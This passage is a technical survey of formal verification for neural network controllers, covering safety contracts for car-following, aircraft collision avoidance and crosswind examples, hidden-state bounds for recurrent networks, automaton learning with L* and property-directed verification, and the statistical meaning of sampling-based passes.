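where the star means "repeat any number of times". The control block is not one particular controller. It is a control envelope, a program that picks any action from a permitted set. The car may always brake at full strength B. It may keep its relative speed only if 2B(p + Tv) > v², and a similar condition covers every other acceleration. The proof uses the invariant p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which means that the gap is at least v²/(2B), the distance that full braking needs to cancel the relative speed.

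Teuber and colleagues set T = 0.1 and B = 100. Suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. Full braking needs 625/200 = 3.125 units, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and no braking can prevent a crash, so the envelope excludes this choice. If the car brakes instead, the gap after 0.1 seconds is 3 and v is −15, which needs only 1.125 units.

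An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that is true of an input and an output exactly when the envelope could have made that choice. VerSAILLE then asks a network verifier to prove

invariant → ModelPlex formula

for every input to the network. To connect the answer to the logic, Teuber and colleagues define a program that behaves exactly like the network, and they prove that this program can replace the envelope without losing the safety guarantee. The proof is by induction on the number of decisions. If the state satisfies the invariant, the network picks an action that the envelope also allows. The plant proof shows that every such action leads back to a state that satisfies the invariant, so the next decision starts from one too. Every run with the network is thus also a run with the envelope, and it inherits safety in the way the previous section described.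 The guarantee has no time limit because neither proof follows the car along its trip. T limits only the time between decisions.

### Polynomial conditions

The condition for the car contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. They also require a simple list of cases, while a ModelPlex formula can nest "and" and "or" to any depth. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to let these verifiers check such formulas for networks made of linear pieces, such as those with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero.

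Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight segments. It then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and sends an existing linear verifier one query per tile, which makes 20 queries for the following car. Because the segments only approximate the curves, an input that the linear verifier reports as a violation may still satisfy the original curved condition. Mosaic therefore checks each reported violation against the exact condition. A ReLU network is a single linear formula in some region around any given input, so Mosaic substitutes that formula for the network and passes the exact polynomial condition to a general-purpose solver. The solver's problem then has no more variables than the network has inputs, however many neurons there are.

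The method is sound and complete for these networks, meaning it reports a violation if and only if one exists. The tiling also makes large contracts feasible. For one of the aircraft networks below, expanding the contract into separate cases could produce 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries.

### What the verifier found

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks for the following car, with 128 and 256 neurons. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, including a region around a gap of 5 and a v of −25. A simulated trip through that region ended in a crash. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake can take over.

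They also tried four tools that track the loop forward in time. On 0.009% of the states, only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. They then used this tool to check whether the loop could ever leave the invariant. The tool could not represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out states near that boundary. With one choice of settings, the check passed the original network, which was known to crash. A wrong action does the most harm in the omitted states, so the check is nearly worthless without them.

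The aircraft case is harder. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration, and researchers had proposed neural networks to store its advice compactly. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network runs. The contract came from an existing proof about safe advisories. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories.

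| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Four stronger versions of these | unsafe | 3.66–4.89 | 5,259–11,323 |

In one violation, the network reverses earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the straight-line approximation alone had produced false alarms. For intruders that are climbing or descending, a partial search found violations even in the two networks listed as safe. The two proofs also do not make the complete system safe, because a safe network's advice can switch the system to an unsafe network at the next step.

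In a third case, a network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. These actions cause a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which uniformly random wind almost never produces.

On a highway-driving benchmark, Prebet and colleagues proved that an envelope for a car following another is safe even when reaction times and braking strength vary. The network they trained did not meet the resulting contract, and they found 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting. They had to train their own network because the benchmark's networks did not use the actions in its written specification. A contract about braking does not apply to those networks because they adjusted a target speed, so "brake" could make the car accelerate. At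 speed 10 with a target of 20, for example, it lowered the target to 15, which was still above the car's speed.

### The wind controller

Teuber and colleagues use one tool to check the plant proof and another to check the network, then join the two results on paper. Daggitt and colleagues object that no machine checks whether both tools used the same contract. In their language, Vehicle, an engineer writes the contract once. Vehicle then generates a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person.

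Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At step t, let pₜ be the car's sideways position, vₜ its sideways velocity, wₜ the wind speed and sₜ the sensor reading. The model is:

- wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + dₜ₊₁, where the wind shift d is at most 1 in size
- pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁
- sₜ = pₜ + eₜ, where the sensor error e is at most 0.25 in size
- vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + c(sₜ, sₜ₋₁), where c is the network

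The contract has an input condition, |sₜ| ≤ 3.25 and |sₜ₋₁| ≤ 3.25, and an output condition:

|c(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) + 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁| < 1.25

If the car keeps drifting as before, its next position will be about 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁. The network's output must offset this expected position to within 1.25. With readings of 2 and then 3, the expected position is 4, so the output must lie between −5.25 and −2.75.

The plant proof follows from the equations. Since vₜ₋₁ + wₜ is the car's last movement, pₜ − pₜ₋₁, the next position is

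pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + c(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) + dₜ₊₁

Let r be the quantity inside the bars of the output condition, so that c = −2sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + r. Replacing each reading by position plus error cancels both positions and leaves

pₜ₊₁ = −2eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + r + dₜ₊₁

The size of the right-hand side is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. So the car is within 3 units of the centre line and the next reading is within 3.25, which is the input condition for the next step. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, the first wind shift moves it by at most 1 unit, and by induction the bound holds at every later step. The tolerance of 1.25 is the largest that a road reaching 3 units to each side allows, and a wider road would permit a less accurate network.

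Daggitt and colleagues proved this theorem in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In each, the network is an unknown function and the contract is an assumption about it. The prover never inspects the weights, so a user has to trust Vehicle and Marabou. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, which shows whether the network has changed since it was verified.

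The next example is a continuous-time plant, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network's inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The contract requires the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose not to exceed a safe limit. The plant proof, about 1,200 lines of Rocq, uses induction on the number of doses. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have peaked, so the old concentration can only fall. Marabou verified that a network with layers of 128 and 64 neurons satisfies the contract. The concentration depends on every earlier dose, but the network needs no memory because it receives the current concentration as an input.

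### What a hidden state changes

Both lines of work deal with feed-forward networks. The wind controller's only memory is the previous sensor reading, and the plant proof already shows that all readings stay within 3.25. A longer window of readings would be bounded the same way. But the entries of a recurrent network's hidden state are not measurements, and the plant's equations do not bound them.

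A small recurrent version of the wind controller, constructed for this report, illustrates the consequences. It receives only the current reading sₜ and stores one number m, which it updates by mₜ = a·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·sₜ, with a between 0 and 1. Its output is −2sₜ + mₜ₋₁. If a = 0, mₜ₋₁ is the previous reading, so the controller again uses a fixed window. If a is larger, mₜ₋₁ also includes older readings.

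The contract fails if m can be any real number. With m = 100 and two readings of 0, the output is 100 instead of a value near 0. The verifier would reject every such controller, including the one with a = 0, because of a value of m that never occurs. The network proof only has to cover the hidden states the loop can reach, so it needs a set that contains them all.

In this example, such a set is easy to find. Each new m is a weighted average of the old m and a reading, so if m starts at 0 and all readings are within 3.25, m stays within 3.25. The controller's error is mₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₁, which equals a(mₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₁) and is therefore at most 6.5a in size. This is below 1.25 if a is below about 0.19. For a = 0.1, the error is at most 0.65, and the old plant proof shows that the car stays on the road forever. For a = 0.5, the proof fails, and the controller is in fact unsafe, because even with a perfect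 sensor, twelve badly timed wind shifts can push the car 3.01 units from the centre.

The limit on m relies on the readings, and the limit on the readings relies on the controller working. Induction keeps this from being circular, because the limits at each step use only those from earlier steps. Besides showing that the contract holds for every hidden state in the chosen set, the network proof must now also show that permitted readings never take the hidden state out of that set.

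For a trained network, the difficulty is finding a small enough set. A standard GRU that starts at zero keeps every entry of its hidden state between −1 and 1, so the hidden state always lies in a cube. But the cube also contains combinations of entries that no history produces, and the contract may fail on those. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem of false alarms. They prove that measuring exactly how much of the reachable set leads to bad actions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula. They therefore estimate it from samples and give a statistical guarantee. Their hardness result does not rule out a contract proof, which only needs a set that contains the reachable hidden states and on which the contract holds.

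Intervals are the simplest candidates. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that they work well for memories like m, where each entry is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 and then receives an input. For LSTM and GRU cells, the computed intervals can grow while the true set of hidden states shrinks. In one two-unit LSTM, the intervals end up at least 0.94 wide, however small the range of inputs. Old errors may also persist in the memory itself. According to *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026), two copies of a standard GRU that start from different hidden states may never converge to the same state, even on identical inputs. The paper proposes a modified GRU whose copies do converge.

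A hidden state also makes the check slower. A single step of a recurrent network is a feed-forward function of the reading and the old hidden state, so Mosaic could in principle handle a ReLU version. But each entry of the hidden state then counts as an input, and Mosaic's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of inputs. The car-following networks have two inputs, while the hidden state of Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor controller would add 16.

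A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no contract proof that joins a bound on an RNN's hidden states to a proof about a physical plant. Several papers come close:

- Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the exact reachable states of a loop, hidden states included, but only for a fixed number of steps and with a second RNN standing in for the plant.
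- *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) carries bounds from step to step for agents with recurrent networks, and checks them against rules in temporal logic.
- *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) proves that the hidden state of a tiny recurrent controller never leaves a certain rectangle, but this controller directs a multiplication procedure and has no physical plant.

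## Checking the accepted runs by learning an automaton

A contract proof for a recurrent controller requires a bound on the hidden state, and useful bounds are hard to find for trained networks. Another approach ignores the hidden state, treats the network R as a black box that accepts or rejects words, and checks whether L(R) ⊆ L(A), where A is the specification. The usual method is to learn a finite automaton that behaves like the network and compare this surrogate with A. Comparing two finite automata is fast and exact, so the only doubt is whether the surrogate matches the network.

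No algorithm can remove that doubt for every network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers the underlying result that the emptiness problem for RNNs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every RNN whether it accepts any word at all. An algorithm that settled L(R) ⊆ L(A) in every case would solve this problem, because if A rejects every word, the inclusion holds exactly when R accepts nothing.

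### Angluin's L* algorithm

Most of the methods below build on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns the smallest finite automaton for an unknown language by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query asks whether a word is in the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word that the automaton classifies wrongly.

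L* keeps the answers in an observation table whose rows and columns are labelled with words. A cell contains 1 if the row's word followed by the column's word is in the language, and 0 if not. The upper rows provide the automaton's states. The lower rows, whose words extend each upper word by one letter, provide the transitions.

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) illustrates the table with the language (ab)*, which contains the empty word, `ab`, `abab` and so on. L* starts with the empty word as the only upper row and the only column, and with `a` and `b` as the lower rows. The empty word is in the language while `a` and `b` are not, so the three cells are 1, 0 and 0. No upper row matches the row of `a`, so the automaton would have no state to enter after reading `a`. L* therefore moves `a` to the upper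 part and adds `aa` and `ab` below. Every lower row now matches an upper row, so the table is closed.

L* can now build an automaton with an accepting start state and one rejecting state. Either letter leads from the start state to the rejecting state. In the rejecting state, `b` leads back to the start state and `a` leaves the automaton where it is. This automaton accepts `ab`, but it also accepts `bb`, so the teacher returns `bb` as a counterexample.

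L* adds `bb` and its beginning, `b`, to the upper rows. The rows of `a` and `b` are now equal, so the automaton would treat these two words alike. But another `b` turns the first into `ab`, which is in the language, and the second into `bb`, which is not. A table with such a clash is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding `b` as a second column:

| Part | Word | Followed by nothing | Followed by `b` |
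|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty word | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | `a` | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | `b` | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | `bb` | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | `ab` | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | `aa`, `ba`, `bba`, `bbb` | 0 | 0 |

The upper rows show three different patterns, so the new automaton has three states: one for words in the language, one for words that still need a `b` to be in it, and one for words that no continuation can bring into it. The teacher confirms this automaton.

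L* stops on any language that has a finite automaton. Two words can share a state if adding the same ending to both always gives two words in the language or two words outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language has a finite automaton exactly when this rule sorts all words into finitely many classes, and the smallest automaton has one state per class. Each counterexample makes L* distinguish at least one more class, so it eventually finds them all and stops.

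### A network as the teacher

For an RNN, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word. Equivalence queries are the weak point. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L∗-Algorithm in Lean*, show which of L*'s guarantees depend on the answers to them. They wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and gave the first machine-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. If a finite automaton recognizes the language and every counterexample is genuine, L* stops with an automaton no larger than the smallest correct one. For that automaton to be correct, the teacher must also never confirm an incorrect one.

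A teacher that tests random words meets the first requirement but not the second. In one demonstration by Mascherbauer and Aichernig, the teacher tried 500 random ten-letter words for each equivalence query. L* found the right four-state automaton, but they could be sure of this only because they already knew the language had one. They mention an older test, the W-method, that gives certainty if one knows an upper limit on the number of states. There is no usable limit for an RNN.

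The network may also have no equivalent finite automaton. For example, a network could learn to accept the words with equal numbers of drains and fills, which requires counting without a bound. L* would then add states forever unless someone set a limit.

### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues replace the equivalence query with two cheaper checks, one of which uses the specification. Their method adapts black-box checking, an earlier technique for systems with finitely many states. It repeats four steps:

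1. L* runs the network on words until its table is closed and consistent, then builds a hypothesis automaton H.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether L(H) ⊆ L(A). This check is exact, because H and A are both finite.
3. If the check fails, it produces a word that H accepts and A forbids. The network then classifies this word. If the network accepts it, the word proves a fault, and the procedure stops. If the network rejects it, H was wrong, and the word goes back to L* as a counterexample.
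4. If the check passes, the procedure samples random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If there is none, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the specification.

The last step tests only whether L(R) ⊆ L(H), not whether the two languages are equal. This is enough because L(H) ⊆ L(A), so L(R) ⊆ L(A) follows even if H accepts some permitted words that the network rejects. Any reported fault is real, because the network accepted a forbidden word. A pass gives only a statistical bound on the probability that a random word is forbidden and the network accepts it.

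Suppose a network for the three-letter tank has learned the rule almost correctly. It locks the inlet when the high-level sensor fires (`h`) and unlocks it after a drain (`d`), but a second `h` also unlocks it. If a fill (`f`) occurs while the inlet is locked, the network rejects the word and all its continuations.

L* first tries the empty word and the three single letters. The network accepts all four, so the first hypothesis has one state and accepts everything. This hypothesis fails the check against the tank rule, which returns the forbidden word `h` `f` as a counterexample. The network rejects this word, so the counterexample doesn't reveal a fault in the network, and L* adds `h` and `h` `f` to the table. The empty word and `h` now have equal rows, but the network accepts a fill after the empty word and not after `h`, so L* adds `f` as a column.

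To complete that column, L* has to run the network on `h` `h` `f`, and the network accepts. In the second hypothesis, `h` leads from Locked back to Free, as it does in the network. The check against the tank rule fails again and produces `h` `h` `f`. The network has already accepted this word, which proves the fault after only 17 different words.

If the network had been correct, the second hypothesis would have been the tank automaton itself. It would have passed the check, leaving only random sampling. The network with the fading memory, which wrongly allows a fill after 69 waits, would very probably pass as well, because it behaves correctly on short words and a random word almost never contains 69 waits between an `h` and an `f`.

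### Comparison with sampling and extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Pure sampling tests random words against the specification without learning an automaton. The other method, extraction followed by checking, runs L* until its automaton approximates the network well, and only then compares that automaton with the specification.

The test cases were the LSTM networks and 138 specifications described earlier. The networks were trained on automata with up to 30 states, and those trained on larger automata had more layers and hidden units. Khmelnitsky and colleagues made each specification by turning some of the original automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each method had ten minutes per case.

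| Method | Average time | Cases with a fault found | Average length of the forbidden word | Average number of words run on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 letters | 28,318 |
| Pure sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 letters | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 letters | 3,701,916 |

Extraction did worst because its goal is to match the network on all inputs, including those irrelevant to the specification. Its final automata had 319 states on average, although the networks had learned from automata with at most 30. Most of those states presumably describe the networks' mistakes. The property-directed method can stop at the first proved fault, and its final automata had 26 states on average.

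Pure sampling was more than four times slower than the property-directed method but found faults in 13 more cases. All these faults are real, so the property-directed method missed a fault in at least 13 cases. However, its counterexamples were ten times shorter, which makes them easier to understand. An engineer debugging a network may accept a few misses in exchange, but misses matter more to one deciding whether to install it, who would be sensible to run both methods.

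At least 122 of the 138 cases contained a fault, so the comparison mostly measures how quickly each method finds one. It provides little evidence about how the methods behave on correct networks.

The result also depends on how the sampled words are chosen. In the 2022 version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sources of words and a five-minute limit. Words with randomly chosen letters led to faults in 94 cases. Words generated with the help of the current hypothesis led to faults in 109 cases and took less than half the time. A search through the words about which the network was least certain led to faults in only 30 cases.

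*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues) also uses the current hypothesis to guide the choice of test words, a practice called conformance testing. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes a method of this kind that won TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from neural networks.

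Property-directed verification and pure sampling differed less on the seven contact-tracing networks, averaging 0.41 and 0.48 seconds, while extraction took almost 11 minutes. Automata with two states were enough to expose the faults. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that sampling's counterexamples were much longer, averaging about 13 people instead of two. But most of that average comes from one network, for which sampling returned a chain of 71 people. Its chains for the other six had between two and seven.

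### From one fault to a family of faults

The hypothesis automaton can also show that a fault is part of a pattern. In the tank example, `h` `h` is a loop, because it returns both the hypothesis and the tank rule to the state they were in after the first `h`. Repeating this loop before the final `h` `f` gives words with four, six or eight `h`s before the fill. The fault is not limited to one word, because the network accepts all of these and opens the inlet after any even number of signals.

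Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a loop a faulty flow, and the `abcee` family described earlier came from one. To find these loops automatically, their program follows the counterexample through H and the specification side by side. At each point, it looks for loops that return to the same pair of states. It inserts 1 to 100 copies of each loop at that point and runs the network on all 100 resulting words. If more than 20 of these words are ones the network accepts but the specification forbids, the program reports a faulty flow. It found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

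The loop comes from the hypothesis, which may be wrong, but each counted word is a real fault because the network itself classifies it. The counts don't show what happens at 101 repetitions, and with a threshold of 20, most words in a reported flow may not be faults. Still, a loop, unlike a random forbidden word of 111 letters, gives an engineer a specific suspicion, such as that the network toggles a lock it should hold.

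### Checking that small changes do not matter

The 2022 version also applies the method to robustness. A network is robust at a word if it gives the same answer for all words that differ only slightly from it. The difference can be measured, for example, by the number of changed letters, or by the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced. For both measures, a finite automaton can recognise all words within a given distance of the original. Robustness is therefore another inclusion in an automaton, and the same procedure can check it.

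One of the experiments changed words only by inserting a dummy letter that has no effect, like the waiting step `w` in the tank. The network with the fading memory would fail such a test, because it correctly rejects `h`, 65 waits and `f` but accepts the same word with four more waits. This check stays close to one chosen word, so it can find a fault that sampling from the whole language would almost certainly miss, but the engineer has to choose a suitable word first.

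Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks on two simple languages, a communication protocol and a model of an online shop. All the networks reached 100% accuracy and passed, so these experiments show how the methods perform when there is no fault to find. On the two simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two forms of sampling. When dummy letters were inserted, it usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of the word's length, whereas sampling took longer for longer words.

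None of these networks controlled a plant. For future work, Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest studying systems in which an RNN-based agent acts on an environment and making a comparison with the results of Akintunde and colleagues.

### Learning the violations directly

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of words that the network accepts but the rule forbids, L(R) ∩ (Σ* ∖ L(A)), rather than the full set of words the network accepts. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network and the rule on the same word and answers yes if the network accepts it and the rule forbids it. The rule does not have to be an automaton. In one experiment it was a short Python program that counts letters in a DNA sequence, and it could also be another network.

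If the learned automaton accepts any word, the network has a fault. L* creates an accepting state only when its table contains a 1, and each 1 marks a word that the network accepted and the rule forbids. Simple extraction does not guarantee this, because an automaton learned from the network alone may accept forbidden words that the network rejects. If the learned automaton accepts no words, the method bounds, with a stated confidence, the probability that a random word is one the network accepts and the rule forbids.

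For the tank network that toggles its lock, the first table contains only zeros, because the empty word and the single letters all satisfy the rule. The first hypothesis is therefore the empty language. The program tests it by sampling random words and looking for a violation. If it finds `h` `h` `f`, the fault is proved, and L* can go on to learn an automaton for the whole set of violations. If it finds none, the procedure ends. An empty result therefore rests on random sampling and a few very short words, and L* contributes almost nothing to it. L* is useful after the first fault is found, because it then describes the faults as a group.

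Mayr and colleagues keep L* from running forever by using Bounded-L*, a variant that limits the number of states and the length of the words. A run that reaches a limit can still prove a fault, because the words in its table remain valid.

One of their experiments comes close to a cyber-physical system. They trained a network to recognise valid event sequences, using 200,000 sequences of up to 16 events each from a model of a car's cruise controller. The network misclassified 0.09% of a test set. They then checked the rule that no brake event may occur before the first `gas` or `acc` event. In the strictest setting, the program tested about 67,000 random words in half a second on average. It found no violation in that setting or in the looser ones.

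Extraction worked much less well on the same network. In the strictest setting, every run reached the 200-second limit. In the two looser settings, seven runs produced an automaton, and five of these violated the rule. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences to check these alarms. The network accepted none of the sequences that violated the rule, so the alarms were probably false. The network only classified recorded events and did not drive a car, so this experiment had no closed loop either.

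An empty result can be due to chance. Another network learned to recognise correctly nested round and square brackets with 99.6% accuracy. In the loosest setting, five runs checked this network against the same rule. One found a violation, and the reported times imply that the other four returned an empty result within milliseconds.

Conversely, a proved fault may not matter in practice. A third network sorted the logs of a distributed file system into normal and abnormal ones. It never labelled an abnormal log as normal in a test on 33,600 logs. Yet every run found sequences that the network labelled as normal despite containing events seen only in abnormal logs. A real file system might never write these sequences. An engineer would need a model of the file system to find out, just as the tank's engineer needs one to exclude words that the tank cannot produce.

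### Sequences of numbers

All these methods require a finite alphabet. Sorting sensor readings into bins provides one, but readings in the same bin can no longer be compared. For example, a finite automaton that reads bins cannot always check a rule that bans filling while the water is higher than it was at the last drain, because both levels may fall in the same bin.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggested register automata for this purpose. A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers, each of which can store a number from the input. Its transitions can compare the current number with a stored one or with a constant. One register is enough to remember the level at the last drain.

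*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) learns such automata from LSTMs and transformers. The program starts with a candidate automaton, changes it at random and mostly keeps the changes that improve its agreement with the network on a set of examples. It then compares the candidate with the network on 600 new sequences and allows at most 30 disagreements. For a sequence on which the two agree, an exact algorithm searches for a nearby sequence, possibly of a different length, that changes the automaton's answer. The network then classifies the nearby sequence. If the network's answer also changes, this proves that the network is not robust. Otherwise, the sequence becomes a new example for the learner.

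Hong and colleagues ran this procedure on 19 tasks with two networks and five measures of distance, for a total of 190 runs. They proved a lack of robustness in 142 runs, accepted an automaton as robust in 38 and reached no conclusion in 10. In the 180 runs that reached a conclusion, the program ran each suspect sequence on the network and discarded 1,837 false alarms, which had changed the automaton's output but not the network's.

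Hong and colleagues point out that the guarantee behind the 38 acceptances covers only the automaton, so the network may still change its answer on a nearby sequence where the automaton does not. The networks they tested recognised patterns such as rising prices or handwritten digits, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a controller. The experiments used at most two registers, and the procedure may become slow for rules that have to remember many numbers, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of registers.

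### Using the hidden states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to build the automaton when a program has access to the network's hidden states. Each hidden state the network reaches becomes a state of the automaton, and each input letter becomes a transition. If two words lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network treats all their continuations alike, so the two words can safely share a state of the automaton. But a network may never return to the same hidden state. The small hand-built tank network passes through infinitely many hidden states, so this method would never finish on it.

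Merging hidden states that are merely similar solves this problem but may introduce errors. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) arranges recorded runs of a network in a tree. It then merges points whose hidden states have nearly the same direction, provided that the network accepts at both points or at neither. The transitions carry intervals of numbers, so the method can handle sensor readings, but the user has to divide the range of readings into classes beforehand. On seven small test languages over the numbers from −10 to 10, the automata had at most four states and agreed with the networks on every test sequence.

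Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud combine the two approaches. They learn the automaton with L* and answer its equivalence queries by dividing the space of hidden states with hyperplanes (flat boundaries).

If the automaton accepts a word that the network rejects, the safety check may raise a false alarm, which a single run of the network exposes. Rejecting a word that the network accepts is more serious, because the check can then miss a real fault. Khmelnitsky and colleagues observe that checking inclusion requires only an over-approximation, an automaton that accepts at least every word the network accepts. Passing the check with such an automaton would prove that the network satisfies the property. The algorithm of Slimi and colleagues ensures that the automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepts, but on other words the automaton can err in either direction.

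## What a statistical pass means once the loop is closed

Unless someone can show that the learned automaton accepts everything the network accepts, a pass rests on random sampling. When the property-directed method returns "property satisfied", the result is a probabilistic statement, with parameters ε and γ, about the random words in the test. Its usefulness to a tank's operator depends on how closely those words resemble the tank's real runs.

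### What the two numbers mean

The test first needs a way to draw random words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues build each word letter by letter. At every point, the word ends with probability p, and otherwise it gains a letter from a fixed distribution, which is uniform by default. A word a₁…aₙ therefore has probability

Pr(a₁…aₙ) = π(a₁) · … · π(aₙ) · (1 − p)ⁿ · p

where π(a) is the probability of the letter a. The average length is 1/p − 1, or nine letters if p = 0.1.

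Let B be the set of words that the network accepts and the specification forbids. A network is ε-approximately correct if Pr(B), the probability that a randomly drawn word is in B, is less than ε. A network without this property passes the test with probability at most γ. This bounds the test's chance of missing a bad network, which is different from the probability that a network is unsafe given that it passed.

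The proof takes a few lines. Suppose Pr(B) is at least ε. One random word falls outside B with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent words all do so with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This is no more than γ once

n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/γ)

The property-directed method looks for words that the network accepts and its hypothesis automaton H rejects. By this stage L(H) ⊆ L(A), so these words include every word in B, and if their total probability is below ε, so is B's. Learning an automaton therefore gives the same guarantee as sampling against the specification directly.

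### How many words are enough

Khmelnitsky and colleagues set ε = γ = 0.0005 in their main experiments. The formula above then requires 15,202 words, none of which may expose a fault.

Their 2020 paper calls for log(2/ε)/(2γ²) words, or about 16.6 million, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed failure rate is likely to be from the true one. But the paper swapped ε and γ, and the correct formula is ln(2/γ)/(2ε²). The swap makes no difference when the two are equal, but with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the correct formula requires 1.84 million words and the printed one only 1,521. A network with a failure probability of 0.001 would pass that shorter test about 22% of the time, instead of at most 5%. *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the conference version by Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, corrects the formula.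 Their 2022 journal version gives the correct formula in the algorithm but still has the swapped one in the proof of the first theorem.

Readers should also check what the symbols mean in other papers. Hong and colleagues use γ for accuracy and ε for the risk of an unlucky test, and their formula is correct with those meanings. At most 30 disagreements in their test of 600 sequences gives 95% confidence only that the network and the automaton agree on at least 90% of sequences.

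Hoeffding's inequality requires a thousand times more words because it is used to estimate the failure rate to within ε, whatever that rate is, while a test that stops at the first fault only has to rule out rates of ε or more. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, advise against Hoeffding's bound even for estimating a rate. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's bound. They also warn against sampling until the interval looks narrow enough, because the decision to stop then depends on the results. Of the ten existing tools that let a user fix the precision in advance, only two used a method with a valid guarantee.

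In the earlier comparison, pure sampling found no fault in 16 of 138 cases. Those runs probably timed out and so gave no guarantee, because the time limit was ten minutes and testing 16.6 million words at about 3,100 words a second would have taken an hour and a half. A test of 15,202 words would have taken about five seconds.

The property-directed method has a further complication, because it may test many hypotheses before one passes. If each test has a risk of γ, the risks add up. In their experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore used

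(1/ε)(ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2)

words, where n is the number of earlier tests. This gives the first test a risk of γ/2, the second γ/4, and so on, so that the total never exceeds γ. The first test needs 16,589 words and each later one about 1,386 more. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same schedule to learn tree automata, which read branching structures instead of words, from networks that classify sequences.

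### Test words are not runs

For the three-letter tank, with equally likely letters and p = 0.1, words of 73 or more letters have a total probability of 0.9⁷³, or about 0.00046. This is below ε = 0.0005, so a network can be wrong on every one of them and still count as ε-approximately correct. Such a network could also pass the test, but this is unlikely because 15,202 random words include about seven of that length. A network that goes wrong only from the 100th letter onward is much more likely to pass, since about two times in three the test contains no word that long. If the tank produces one event a minute, it reaches its 100th letter in under two hours.

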